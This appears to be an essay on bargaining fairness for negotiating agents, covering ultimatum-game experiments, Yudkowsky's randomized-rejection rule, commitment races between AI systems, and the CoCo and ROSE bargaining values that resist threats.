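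The printer seller may be in that proposer's position. If another customer will pay $960, the firm's refusal costs him nothing, and the firm has given up $40 without punishing him. An agent that behaved as people do would have to allow for this, and would probably accept low offers in competitive markets and on very large contracts. A designer who had studied only two-player games for $10 would make the agent reject such offers much more readily.

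### Refusals in other societies

Most early participants were students in rich countries. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and published the first results in 2001. Average offers ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga made mostly low offers and refused only one of them.

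In some of these places few people made low offers, so the researchers had little evidence of how responders would have treated such offers. In a second round of fieldwork, they therefore asked responders in advance which offers they would refuse. Henrich and colleagues reported in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) that all fifteen populations in that round showed some willingness to pay to punish, and that this willingness increased as the division became more unequal. How much they would punish varied widely between populations.

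Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, proposers often offered more than half, and responders often rejected these offers. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, a section of an economics textbook, suggests that the responders may have disliked inequality even when it favoured them, or may not have wanted the social debt that comes with a large gift.

The debt seems the better explanation. Someone who expects to repay a gift with interest, whenever the giver chooses, has an ordinary reason to decline it. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can explain a person turning down $8 out of $10 only if their *b* is above 4/3, and turning down $6 only if it is above 3. Fehr and Schmidt rule out such values, since even a person with a *b* of 1 would throw away a dollar just to be less far ahead.

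Such a responder may turn down $8 because she thinks the offer is too large, though she would be happy with $5. The responder who insists on $9 also turns down $8, but because it is too small. An agent that copied the first responder's refusals without having her obligations would lose its principal money for no reason.

Despite this variation, all these people may care about fairness and disagree about what a windfall is, or about what accepting one commits them to. But a designer can't derive a single rule from what people do. An agent that refuses offers as students in Cologne did would seem touchy to the Machiguenga, and it might seem greedy to people who decline large gifts.

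### Refusals that punish nobody

When a responder rejects an 8/2 split in the ordinary ultimatum game, she punishes the proposer, makes their payoffs equal and shows that she won't be pushed around. Experimenters have tried to separate these effects.

In one experiment described in Fehr and Schmidt's survey, rejecting an offer took $2 from each player instead of everything. A responder who rejected an 8/2 split left the proposer with $6 and herself with nothing, so the gap between them stayed at $6. In this game 19% of responders rejected 8/2, compared with 56% in the standard game. Some people evidently want to hurt a proposer who has treated them badly even if they remain just as far behind him, though many others reject an offer only when doing so makes the outcome more equal.

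Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues used an "impunity game" in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009). In this game, a responder who rejects an offer loses her own share, but the proposer keeps his. If she refuses 2 out of 10, he still gets 8 and she gets 0, so refusing only widens the gap between them. Between 30% and 40% of responders still refused unfair offers, compared with 60% to 70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the refusal.

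These people were not enforcing a norm on the proposer, who lost nothing and, in the private version, did not know about the refusal. Yamagishi and colleagues think that anger commits people to behaving consistently, even when this leaves them worse off at the moment, and that they gain a useful reputation over time. If so, the habit may be sensible even though a particular private refusal is not. Whether the habit benefits them in the long run is a separate question.

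In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012), the same group asked whether people who refuse unfair offers also treat others better. Participants played several games, including a dictator game and a trust game, in which one player can reward another for trusting him. Those who rejected unfair offers were no more generous, cooperative or trustworthy than the rest. Judging by what they said afterwards, they seemed to be refusing to accept an inferior position.

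That is a serious problem for anyone who takes refusals as a sign of fair-mindedness. A responder who hates being treated as an inferior may be quite willing to treat others that way. Some responders may also refuse out of spite. Fehr and Schmidt's survey reports an experiment by Andreoni and Miller in which 23% of participants reduced another person's payoff when that person was better off than they were. In some public-goods experiments, people even pay to punish those who contribute generously. But a wish to hurt whoever has more doesn't explain why responders refuse much less often when the proposer had no better option. People probably refuse for different reasons, and one person may have several at once.

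### Copying the disposition into a machine

Self-respect is a good reason for a person to give up her own dollar, since she knows how much the insult matters to her and bears the loss herself. When an agent turns down $1 in private, without affecting the seller or his next offer, its principal loses the dollar and gains no self-respect unless the principal wanted the refusal. These impunity refusals are therefore the part of human behaviour that an agent has least reason to copy. A language model that learned to bargain from human examples might copy them anyway, because people can use the same words to refuse an offer for any of these motives.

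Something closer to Fehr and Schmidt's formula would be easier to defend, because the principal could set the numbers. In the printer example, the usual supplier charges $1,000 and the seller's cost is $800. At a price of $960, the firm would gain $40 of the $200, or a fifth, and refusing would cost the seller $4 for every dollar the firm gave up. A firm with an *a* of 1/3 would be indifferent between accepting and refusing. With an *a* of 0.5 it would insist on a quarter of the gain and pay at most $950, and with an *a* of 1 it would pay at most about $933. The agent could set *a* without showing the firm's manager the formula, by asking how much an overcharging seller would have to lose before she would give up a dollar to make him lose it. If she answered that no amount would be enough, the agent would accept any offer better than no deal.

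This partly answers the objection that nobody authorised the agent to spend money on punishment. It also keeps the agent from demanding nine tenths of the gain, as long as its standard remains an equal division. Equal division is less clearly the right standard here than in the laboratory, because the seller may have paid for a warehouse that the calculation ignores, or the firm may have spent weeks finding the seller.

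The agent also has to know how large the gain is, which depends on the seller's cost. Sellers would have a reason to exaggerate their costs, since a higher cost makes the same price look fairer.

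## Rejecting just often enough that unfairness does not pay

An agent with a fixed threshold loses the whole deal whenever the other side has a slightly different idea of what is fair. If a firm's agent thinks $900 is the fair price for the printer and the seller sincerely thinks it is $902, the agent gives up a saving of $98 over a disagreement about $2. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids most of that loss by having the agent accept an unfair offer some of the time, and refuse it just often enough that the other side would have earned more by making a fair one.

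### From worse bargains to random refusals

Yudkowsky described an early version in 2013, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each player ends with 8 points if they always betray each other and 12 if they always cooperate. Suppose one player insists on betraying once while the other cooperates throughout, which would give him 14 points and her 9. She would get one point more by agreeing than from constant mutual betrayal, but Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse, because nobody will offer 12 to a player known to accept 9.

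But the other player may sincerely believe that 11 for her and 13 for him is fair, and that an even split favours her. Yudkowsky suggested that the two could settle for a worse bargain, such as 10 for her and 11 for him. Both get less than she thinks fair, so he gains nothing from having a standard that favours him. A player could prepare a list of such bargains, starting with the one she thinks fair and giving the other side less at each step: 100 points each, then 98 for her and 99 for him, then 96 and 98. If both players do this and their standards aren't too far apart, they should reach an agreement.

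Stuart Armstrong replied with a less wasteful version, in which each player gets what the other thinks that player deserves. Here she would get 11 and he would get 12. But he gets 12 whatever he says she deserves, so he has no reason to be generous, and if he has even the slightest wish to hurt her, he can do so without losing anything.

Another reply replaced the worse bargain with a lottery. She agrees to his 11–13 split 80% of the time, and otherwise they betray each other and get 8 each. His expected score is then 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points, the same as from an even split, and hers is 10.4. To make him prefer the even split, she has to agree slightly less than 80% of the time. A lottery suits the ultimatum game because the responder can't change the offer, only accept it or leave both players with nothing.

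Yudkowsky had a formula for the ultimatum game by 2016 and later used it in a novel. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes the scene, with the sums changed to $10. In it, older children tell younger ones to accept a 6:4 split with a probability slightly below 5/6. Refusing some of the time keeps people from profiting when they skew their estimate of what is fair in their own favor. The children insist that this isn't retaliation, since a low offer might be an honest mistake.

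### Fair sets

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes the 2013 idea. Each player has a fair set, which contains the outcomes in which she does not think the others have exploited her. It can include outcomes in which she exploits them. From the outcomes in every player's fair set, the procedure chooses one that is Pareto optimal, which means that no other outcome in all the fair sets would help someone without hurting anyone.

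The fair sets might have no outcome in common unless they meet a condition. Whatever the other players do, each player must have some reply that leaves her unexploited, and her replies must vary continuously, in a technical sense, with what the others do. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the sets overlap.

One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player chooses a probability of cooperating and receives twice the other's probability minus her own. If both always cooperate, each gets 1, and if neither ever does, each gets 0. Suppose each player objects only to getting less than the other. Then the two both accept an outcome only if they cooperate equally often, and the best such outcome is for both to cooperate every time.

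Suppose both players are greedier. Each thinks she should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give her 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every point she falls short of 1.1, she wants the other to fall a further 0.1 below 0.8. In the best outcome that both accept, each cooperates about 77% of the time and gets about 0.77. If a greedy player faces someone who only wants equality, both again get about 0.77, whereas she would have got 1 if she had wanted equality too.

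### Choosing a policy

A responder who follows causal decision theory and cares only about money will never refuse $4 once it has been offered. Yudkowsky recommends random refusal to agents that follow what he calls logical decision theory, a family that includes updateless and functional decision theory. Such an agent chooses the policy (a rule for replying to every possible offer) that would earn the most if proposers can predict it, and follows that policy even after seeing the offer.

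Suppose a proposer wants as much money as he can get, can offer only whole dollars and correctly predicts how often the responder will refuse each offer. If she accepts everything, he offers $1. If she refuses everything below $5, he offers $5. He also offers $5 if she refuses $4 slightly more than one time in six and refuses lower offers more often. Always refusing low offers and refusing them at random earn her the same amount as long as every proposer predicts her correctly and cares only about money. But if some proposers misjudge her or think $4 is fair, she earns more by refusing at random because she collects the $4 most of the time.

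The same reasoning can recommend demanding $9, since a proposer who follows causal decision theory would give in. Yudkowsky says that when both sides choose policies, it is unclear who should yield, and that nobody has derived a formal answer from first principles. He supplies the fair share himself, as a natural point for the two sides to meet. Choosing a policy explains why an agent would go through with a costly refusal, but not how much the agent should insist on.

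These theories have met resistance in academic philosophy. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a published referee's report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tries to explain why and argues that their account is wrong. An orthodox theorist can agree that an agent benefits from being the sort who refuses $4, yet still think it irrational to refuse the $4 when it is offered.

A designer who writes an agent's rules before it meets any seller may not need to choose between decision theories. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that causal decision theory also allows useful commitments made in advance. The theories disagree about an agent that faces the offer without having had a chance to commit.

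### Working out the probability

Say that by the responder's standard the proposer's fair share is $5. An offer of *x* leaves him with 10 − *x* if she accepts. If she accepts with probability *p*, he expects *p*(10 − *x*). She wants this to be less than $5, so she needs

*p* < 5/(10 − *x*).

For an offer of $4 the limit is 5/6, and for $1 it is 5/9. The table gives each side's average earnings at the limit. In practice she accepts a little less often, so the proposer earns slightly under $5 on average.

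| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Destroyed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $2 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $1 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Refusing every offer below $5 would leave both sides with nothing in each of the last four rows. Other acceptance curves would also make $5 the proposer's best offer, but the limit in the table is the most lenient one that does. If the responder accepted each offer with a probability equal to the share offered, for instance, she would take $4 only 40% of the time.

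Yudkowsky's formula raises the limit to the power 1.01, which gives a value just below it. The proposer then expects about $4.99 if he offers $4 and about $4.97 if he offers $1, so he loses a little more the less he offers.

People are much harsher towards very low offers, but they can be too lenient towards slightly unfair ones. In figures that Yudkowsky quotes, participants who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to check an intuitive answer, accepted 92% of $4 offers. A proposer facing them would average $5.52 by offering $4, more than the $4.95 from offering $5.

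### A margin of three cents

The rule destroys little money because it makes unfair offers only barely unprofitable, but this means that a few pushovers, who accept any offer, can make unfair offers profitable. If all other responders refuse anything below $5, offering $1 pays only when more than 56% of responders are pushovers. If the others follow Yudkowsky's formula instead, it pays once about 0.7% are, because the proposer loses only three cents on average against a responder using the formula and gains an extra $4 from a pushover.

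Yudkowsky sees the problem and suggests that it may explain why people are so harsh. In his example, most responders accept a $3 offer 70% of the time, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but some "doves" accept it 90% of the time, which gives him $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, he should offer everyone $3.

The responder needs only a small adjustment if she knows roughly how many others accept any offer. When a tenth of responders do, the rest need only lower their acceptance rate for a $1 offer from about 55% to 50%. But she may not know, and proposers may overestimate their chances. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that a flat refusal gives a calculating proposer the same incentive to offer half, whereas random rejection lets an over-optimistic one persuade himself that he'll be lucky.

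The proposer also has to believe that the responder will follow the lottery. *Probabilistic Negotiation* comes from an employee who tried the rule at work before an annual review. The employee told the boss there was a 100% chance of staying after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a poor one and 50% after being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and a ten-sided die came up 6, so the employee stayed. The boss didn't see the roll, and had turned down an offer to fix the random number in advance in a form that could be checked. The employee and the boss both worked in financial risk, and a commenter warned that colleagues elsewhere would probably take such a notice as a nasty game.

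A purchasing agent could prove its random draws to a seller more easily than a person could. But it would still have to tell its principal that it had turned down a $40 saving because of a random number, which is a good reason to get the principal's permission first.

### Chicken and the button

The same calculation works in other games. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. If both swerve, neither gains anything. If one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 5. If neither swerves, both lose 100. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each expects (5 − 1)/2, or 2 points. Suppose one driver rejects the coin toss and commits to driving straight. If the other swerves with probability *p*, the first expects 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is less than the 2 points from the coin toss as long as *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%.

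So she can yield 97% of the time and still leave him worse off, on average, than if he had agreed to the coin. He expects 1.85 points. She expects about −4, compared with −1 if she always yielded and −100 if she never did. A 3% risk is enough because the crash would be so bad for him. It would be just as bad for her, and if she plays only once, with her life at stake, the average may not reassure her much.

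Bob can use the rule against Alice's button. She ends with $11,000 if he pays, $9,500 if he refuses and she presses it, and $10,000 if she never threatens him. He makes the threat unprofitable by paying slightly less than one time in three.

That assumes she always presses the button when he refuses. If she presses it only half the time, Bob has to pay less often than one time in five, and if she never presses it, any chance of payment rewards her for threatening him. The ultimatum game doesn't have this complication, because the responder's refusal always costs the proposer his share. A target of threats has to estimate how often the other side is bluffing, and will reward bluffers if the estimate is too low.

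### The same rule with a $9 standard

The formula does not require the fair share to be half. Suppose the responder believes that $9 is hers by right and $1 is the proposer's. She then accepts a lower offer of *x* with a probability just under 1/(10 − *x*). She takes $8 just under half the time and an even offer of $5 just under one time in five. With the even offer, each side gets about $1 on average and about $8 is lost. A proposer who knows this and wants only money will offer $9, because he keeps $1 for certain and would expect slightly less from any lower offer.

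The rule therefore protects a responder whose standard is reasonable, but it also lets one with an unreasonable standard extort money. Either way, it gives her a reason to insist on her standard. Rules that compute a fair share from the facts of the bargain are an attempt to set a reasonable standard.

The proposer can defend himself by applying the rule in reverse. If he thinks $5 each is fair and meets a responder who accepts nothing below $9, he can offer her $9 with a probability just under 5/9 and otherwise offer less. At 50%, which Yudkowsky suggests as one option, she averages $4.50 and would have done better by asking for half. This costs the proposer 50 cents on average, because he would have kept $1 every time by giving in. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can gain by claiming more than others think fair. That holds as long as the others defend their standards this way, but a proposer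 who only maximizes his own payoff will offer her the $9 every time.

A greedy responder can also lower her own earnings by choosing the wrong acceptance curve. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asks why she shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. The proposer's best reply is then to offer $6.67, but she accepts that offer only four times in nine, so she averages $2.96.

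### What an honest disagreement costs

Suppose the proposer sincerely thinks his fair share of the $10 is *A*, so he offers 10 − *A*. The responder sincerely thinks hers is *B*, so she thinks he deserves 10 − *B*. If their claims add up to more than $10, she accepts with a probability of about (10 − *B*)/*A*, and together they lose an average of 10(*A* + *B* − 10)/*A*.

| Proposer's claim | Responder's claim | Chance of a deal | Destroyed on average |
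|---|---|---|---|
| $5.10 | $5 | 98% | $0.20 |
| $6 | $5 | 83% | $1.67 |
| $6 | $6 | 67% | $3.33 |
| $5 | $9 | 20% | $8.00 |
| $9 | $9 | 11% | $8.89 |

The rule works best when the claims overlap only slightly. If they overlap by ten cents, the players lose twenty cents between them, whereas with a flat refusal they would lose the whole $10. When both players want most of the money, the rule does hardly better than a flat refusal.

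The responder also bears more of the loss. However far apart their claims are, the proposer earns on average about what the responder thinks he deserves. If both claim $6, he averages $4 and she averages $2.67, because the split she sometimes rejects gives her the smaller part.

For a car or a printer, the two sides might differ by a few per cent. In a contract that covers price, delivery, liability and who owns the data, they could differ by much more. Regular partners can move towards a common standard as they see which offers fail. But if a responder lowers her claim whenever proposers refuse to meet it, they can exploit her again by holding out until she does.

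### When the agent doesn't know the other side's gain

The formula depends on the proposer's gain, which a buyer rarely knows. In the printer example, where the seller's cost is $800, an equal division gives a price of $900 and each side gains $100. At $960 the seller would gain $160, so the agent should accept just under 62.5% of the time. The firm then saves $25 on average instead of $40.

If the seller's cost is $930, an equal division gives a price of $965, so $960 is a generous offer. An agent that can't tell this seller from one whose cost is $800 has no good option. If it always accepts $960, the seller with the lower cost can pretend to have the higher one. If it accepts 62.5% of the time, it turns away an honest seller 37.5% of the time.

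When an agent knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs, the cautious course is never to give in, because any chance of yielding might make the threat worthwhile. With some information, it can yield with a probability low enough that the threat isn't worthwhile on any plausible estimate of those payoffs. This approach is reasonable for extortion but works badly for shopping, because an agent that refused every price whose fairness it couldn't establish would buy almost nothing. The agent therefore has to know whether it faces a threat or an ordinary offer before it can decide how to act when it lacks information.

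Yudkowsky adds that the agent must allow for the other side's alternatives. Suppose the firm regards $900 as fair, but the seller could make $80 by selling the printer to someone else. A refusal would then cost him only $80, so the agent can accept $960 no more than 25% of the time. If he could make $100 elsewhere, he would gain by offering $960 unless the agent refused every time, and even then he would lose nothing.

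### Opponents that cannot respond to incentives

As Yudkowsky observes, a farmer shouldn't leave a poor crop to rot, even if it is in some sense an unfair split. Refusing the grain won't make the field yield more. Likewise, a driver should always swerve to avoid a falling boulder.

He treats a field differently from a robot whose code rejects everything below $9, even though neither can respond to incentives. Somebody may have built the robot to reject those offers because they expected people to give in, so he would offer it $9 no more than 55% of the time. If people always gave in to simple machines, anyone who wanted $9 could turn themselves into one, or send one.

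On this view, the important question is whether the agent's policy could have influenced what its opponent is like. It could have influenced a salesman with no authority to lower his price, because his employer can decide how much authority to give him. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagines a harder case, in which a proposer says that he drew his offer at random before he knew whom he would meet, and that the responder's published probabilities are now irrelevant. He couldn't have been reacting to her in particular, but he may have chosen which offers to draw from by guessing how responders in general behave. If thousands of responders run the same software as she does, her policy was a large part of what he was guessing about.

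An agent that mistakes a disguised opponent for a natural constraint rewards the opponent's employer for the disguise. The agent can also make the opposite mistake, and it then wastes grain by punishing a natural constraint as if it were an opponent.

### The other side can commit too

The rule works on a proposer who looks at the responder's policy and then chooses his best reply. DiGiovanni asks why a proposer would do that. The responder keeps her policy independent of his because responders who adapt to proposers get low offers. A proposer can reason the same way and fix his offer at $1 without looking at anyone's policy, and every responder who adapts will accept it.

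Under what DiGiovanni calls the "Fair Policy", an agent makes a fair demand and refuses unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He argues that this policy would settle bargaining only if nearly all capable agents adopted it, or if each could count on the others to adapt, and he finds neither assumption plausible. Even agents with the same decision theory might model the situation differently, or have learned from different opponents.

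The small margin makes his objection stronger. If a proposer commits to offering $1 to an agent that follows Yudkowsky's formula, the proposer expects $4.97 and the agent expects 55 cents. Compared with an even split, the proposer loses three cents and the agent loses nearly $4.50. A flat refusal would have cost the proposer the full $5.

Both sides can also commit at the same time. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either learns that they conflict, much like Schelling's crossed letters. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two conflict, but might fear that a rival who knew about the promise would demand more.

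Defenders of the rule can reply that it shouldn't matter who commits first. An agent that chooses its policy as if it hadn't seen the offer will treat a committed offer of $1 like any other offer of $1, so the proposer gains nothing by committing early. DiGiovanni grants that this could prevent careless commitments, if agents can decide this way and convince others that they do. But when two such agents each ignore what the other has demanded, he says, they are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each has a reason to insist on its demand if it expects the other to give in, and nothing guarantees that their expectations match.

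A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay suggests that an agent might read its opponent's code, see that the opponent will refuse a high demand, and lower its own demand. DiGiovanni answers that an agent committed to a high demand can hope that a fair-minded opponent will do the same.

A better reply is that the two positions aren't equally attractive. There is one even split but many lopsided ones, so agents that ask for half will usually make compatible demands, while agents that ask for 90% will clash with each other and with everyone who asks for half. DiGiovanni largely agrees. He expects aggressive demands to be unusual because they are riskier, and he expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. He worries about exceptions, such as an agent that doesn't much mind a fight or is very sure that its opponent will back down.

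He applies this to Yudkowsky's earlier idea of falling back on worse bargains. Suppose an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, faces one called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will give way rather than fight. If Clippy agrees to the fallback, Friendly has less to fear from a disagreement and might demand more, so Clippy declines. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had declined. That is much harder than proving what it is demanding now.

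Another commenter would leave such problems to future AI systems, which should be better at solving them. DiGiovanni thinks some of the problems can wait, but he warns that early systems, or the people who build them, might make bad commitments that their successors can't undo.

How much the objection matters depends on who is bargaining. A seller who sets prices by watching which ones fail is adapting to buyers, even if he has never heard of this rule. If purchasing agents turn down $960 often enough, he will find that $900 earns more. Even a seller who fixes one price for everybody has to estimate how many will pay it. The rule is much less useful to two powerful parties who meet once, with no record to learn from and a great deal to lose if their demands clash. DiGiovanni is mostly concerned with parties like these, and he now works on safe Pareto improvements, which leave each side's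 demands unchanged and make a failed bargain less destructive.

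## Bargaining rules that give no weight to destructive power

Yudkowsky's formula for random rejection takes the fair share as given, so a responder who thinks she deserves $9 can use it to enforce $9. An agent could instead compute the fair share first, using a rule that treats both sides alike, and punish only offers that fall short of it. To prevent extortion, the rule must not give anyone a larger share for acquiring a new way to hurt the other side. The standard rule in game theory does give them a larger share, so supporters of this approach have looked for a replacement.

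### Choosing threats before bargaining

The standard rule goes back to the mathematician John Nash, whose *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier theory of bargaining to cases in which the players can threaten each other. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes his procedure as having two stages. First, each player declares a threat that they will carry out if the two fail to agree, and the threats together fix the disagreement point. Then the players choose the outcome that is best for them jointly and share what they gain over that point.

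Suppose the players can pay each other, and *s* is the most they can earn together. If their threats would leave Alice with *a* and Bob with *b*, they gain *s* − *a* − *b* by agreeing, and each takes half. Alice therefore ends with

*a* + (*s* − *a* − *b*)/2 = (*s* + *a* − *b*)/2.

Only the difference between *a* and *b* affects Alice's share. She does best with the threat that would leave her furthest ahead of Bob, even if it would hurt them both, and he does best with the threat that would keep her lead smallest. This contest is zero-sum, so by John von Neumann's minmax theorem it has a definite value *d*, the lead that Alice can secure however Bob plays. Alice gets *s*/2 + *d*/2 and Bob gets *s*/2 − *d*/2.

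Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call this the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. They split a game into two parts. In the first, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so they share the same goal. In the second, each player receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's CoCo value is the highest payoff possible in the first part plus that player's minmax value in the second.

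In the simplest example, one player can decline to act, which leaves both with nothing, or make a sacrifice that costs her $1 and brings the other player $3. The most they can earn together is $2. She can keep their payoffs equal by declining, so *d* is zero and each should end with $1. To reach that split, she makes the sacrifice and he pays her $2.

Kohlberg and Neyman give an example with a less visible advantage. Alice and Bob each choose between her plan and his. If both choose Alice's plan, she gets $2 and Bob gets $1, and if both choose his, the amounts are reversed. If each chooses their own plan, she loses $1 and he loses $2. If each chooses the other's plan, she loses $2 and he loses $1. Alice finishes $1 ahead of Bob whenever she chooses her own plan, whatever he does, even though the game looks symmetrical. The CoCo value is therefore $2 for her and $1 for him.

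### A $20 button

Now let Alice and Bob divide $10. Alice names an offer and Bob names a threshold at the same time, and they get nothing if her offer is below his threshold. Either of them can prevent a deal, so neither can guarantee getting more than the other. The CoCo value gives each of them $5.

Then Alice acquires a button that destroys $20 of Bob's property and costs her nothing to press. If she refuses to deal and presses it, she has nothing and he loses $20, so *d* is now 20. The most they can earn together is still $10, because their best joint plan is not to press the button. Alice gets 5 + 10, or $15, and Bob gets 5 − 10, or minus $5. Bob gives her the whole $10 and pays her another $5 of his own to keep her from pressing the button, even though she would gain nothing by pressing it.

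| Who has a button | Disagreement point (Alice, Bob) | CoCo value (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0, $0 | $5, $5 |
| Alice | $0, −$20 | $15, −$5 |
| Both | −$20, −$20 | $5, $5 |

If both sides expect to settle by this rule, each has a reason to build a button. Suppose a button costs $4. Alice gains $10 if only she has one, and Bob then gains $10 by building his own. Each is back to receiving $5, but has spent $4 on a button that neither uses.

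Diffractor objects to CoCo for this reason in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. If Alice finds an action that she doesn't care about but that Bob would pay $1,000 to avoid, the rule entitles her to $500. In Baumann's example, Alice could spend $500 to wipe out Bob's $10,000, and she demanded $1,000. Under CoCo, she could have asked for $4,750.

That may be a reasonable estimate of what a threatener can get. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the same idea to any number of players and use it to value positions of power. If the output of a very large group depends on one regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth 25% of the output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42%, but if either one's approval is enough, they are together worth only 8.5%. If a sole regulator expects a punishment equal to half the lost output for blocking approval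 without good reason, the value of the position falls from 25% to about 6%. Kohlberg and Neyman interpret such figures as a measure of the temptation to extract bribes and hope they will help people design laws that reduce it, but a purchasing agent that used the figures as its standard of fairness would pay the bribes.

CoCo also has defenders. One commenter on Diffractor's essay is uneasy with dismissing a threat because nobody would want to carry it out. The commenter argues that an agent that can choose any policy can choose to drive straight in Chicken if talks fail, and might be right to. Another thinks CoCo looks ugly mainly because people care about one another and already live under agreements that exclude such threats. This commenter thinks CoCo could still correctly describe how agents without those feelings or agreements would bargain.

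Neither defence addresses the arms race in the table. Even agents without empathy would rather not spend $4 each on buttons, and they could avoid the expense by adopting a rule under which buttons are worthless.

### What has to go

CoCo is the only rule that meets a particular set of reasonable-looking conditions, so any replacement has to break at least one of them. Diffractor rejects the condition that a player never loses by gaining an option. In Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel can only go straight, so any sensible opponent will swerve. If she gets a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that she swerve some of the time. Similarly, Bob might pay a good deal to someone who was bound to destroy his property through no choice of their own, but that doesn't mean he should pay Alice, who can choose not to press the button.

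Diffractor first proposed changing the disagreement point. Each side's fallback would have to be something it would want to do if talks failed, given what the other was doing, and the two would split the gains over that point equally. But a game can have many such pairs of fallbacks, and the proposal doesn't specify which to use.

A tiny change in payoffs can also change its result a lot. Alice is indifferent to pressing a free button, so she might as well leave it alone, and she and Bob get $5 each. If pressing it gave her one cent's worth of pleasure, she would want to press it whenever talks failed. Bob's fallback would drop to minus $20, and Alice's share would rise to about $15.

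### Taking turns to go first

In 2022 Diffractor proposed a replacement called the ROSE value, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. In the simplest case, Bob chooses what to do and Alice can only pay him. His favourite act earns him $41 and her nothing, while another would earn him $21 and her $60. She offers him $20.01 to choose the second act, just enough to make it better for him than the first. He accepts and finishes with $41.01, and she keeps $39.99.

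Diffractor proves that this is the only solution, give or take the cent, that meets five conditions. Each player gets at least what they could guarantee alone. The players waste no money. Adding an option that duplicates existing ones changes nothing. Gaining options never makes Bob worse off, which is reasonable here because Alice can do nothing but pay. And Alice doesn't pay Bob more for bringing a gun he has no wish to fire.

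The proof starts from an artificial game in which Bob has only those of his original acts that give Alice at least $40, plus a special act that gives him $41 and her $40. He can guarantee himself $41 and she is sure of $40. Those amounts add up to the whole $81, so they must be the shares. Bob then gets free ways to destroy either player's money, and the shares stay the same by the condition about the gun. Next, he gets back the rest of his original acts. Each gives Alice less than $40 and Bob no more than $41, so he could already produce the same result by using the special act and destroying some money. These acts are therefore duplicates, and adding them doesn't change the shares. Finally, Bob loses the special act and the means of destruction, which leaves the original game. He can't get more than $41 with fewer options, but his favourite act still guarantees him that much. Alice gets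 the other $40.

When both sides can act, the calculation has four steps.

1. Let Alice go first and commit to some act. Bob sees it and would reply with whatever earns him the most. She pays him a cent more than that to reply in the way that is best for them jointly, and keeps the rest. She chooses the act that leaves her the most. Call this amount *A*.
2. Her act may not belong to the best plan overall. Bob therefore proposes that they follow the best plan, promises her *A* and a cent, and keeps what remains of *s*.
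3. Now let Bob go first. He can secure an amount *B* in the same way, and Alice keeps what remains.
4. Average the two cases, as if a coin decided who went first. Alice gets *s*/2 + (*A* − *B*)/2 and Bob gets *s*/2 − (*A* − *B*)/2.

If the first player acts at random, the second sees the probabilities but not the outcome. The formula has the same form as CoCo's, but *A* − *B* replaces the lead Alice could secure by fighting.

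In the $10 game, if Alice goes first she offers nothing, and Bob can do no better than accept, so *A* is 10. If Bob goes first he sets his threshold at $10, so *B* is also 10. Each player therefore gets $5.

If Alice has the button again and presses it, the joint total and the most Bob could earn on his own both fall by $20, so the gap between these amounts stays at $10. When Bob goes first, she gains nothing by pressing it in reply. So *A* and *B* are both still 10, and the ROSE value is still $5 each.

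Diffractor proves more generally that giving all the players buttons of any strength, free to press alongside any other act, would not change anyone's ROSE value. A tiny preference for pressing the button changes the shares only slightly. If Alice gets one cent's worth of pleasure from pressing it, her share rises from $5.00 to $5.01, so Bob in effect pays her a cent not to press it. ROSE also removes the hidden advantage in Kohlberg and Neyman's game of two plans. In that game, *A* and *B* both equal $2, so each player gets $1.50.

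For games with more than two players, Diffractor tried splitting the players into opposing teams and applying the two-player rule to each pair of teams. This failed when one player was a bomb in a shared house that would lose $1 by not exploding. No team gains from having to compensate the bomb, so the calculation assigns it a payoff slightly above minus $1. The bomb can guarantee itself zero by exploding, so it explodes. The final version puts all the players in a random order and lets each extract surplus from those who come later, which gives everyone at least what they could guarantee alone.

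### When failing to agree gets worse

Suppose Bob would owe a customer $20 if he and Alice failed to agree, for reasons that have nothing to do with her. Alice has no button, but she can refuse to deal, so CoCo again gives her $15. Under ROSE each still gets $5, as long as the $10 is all they can divide, because whoever goes first can still claim all of it.

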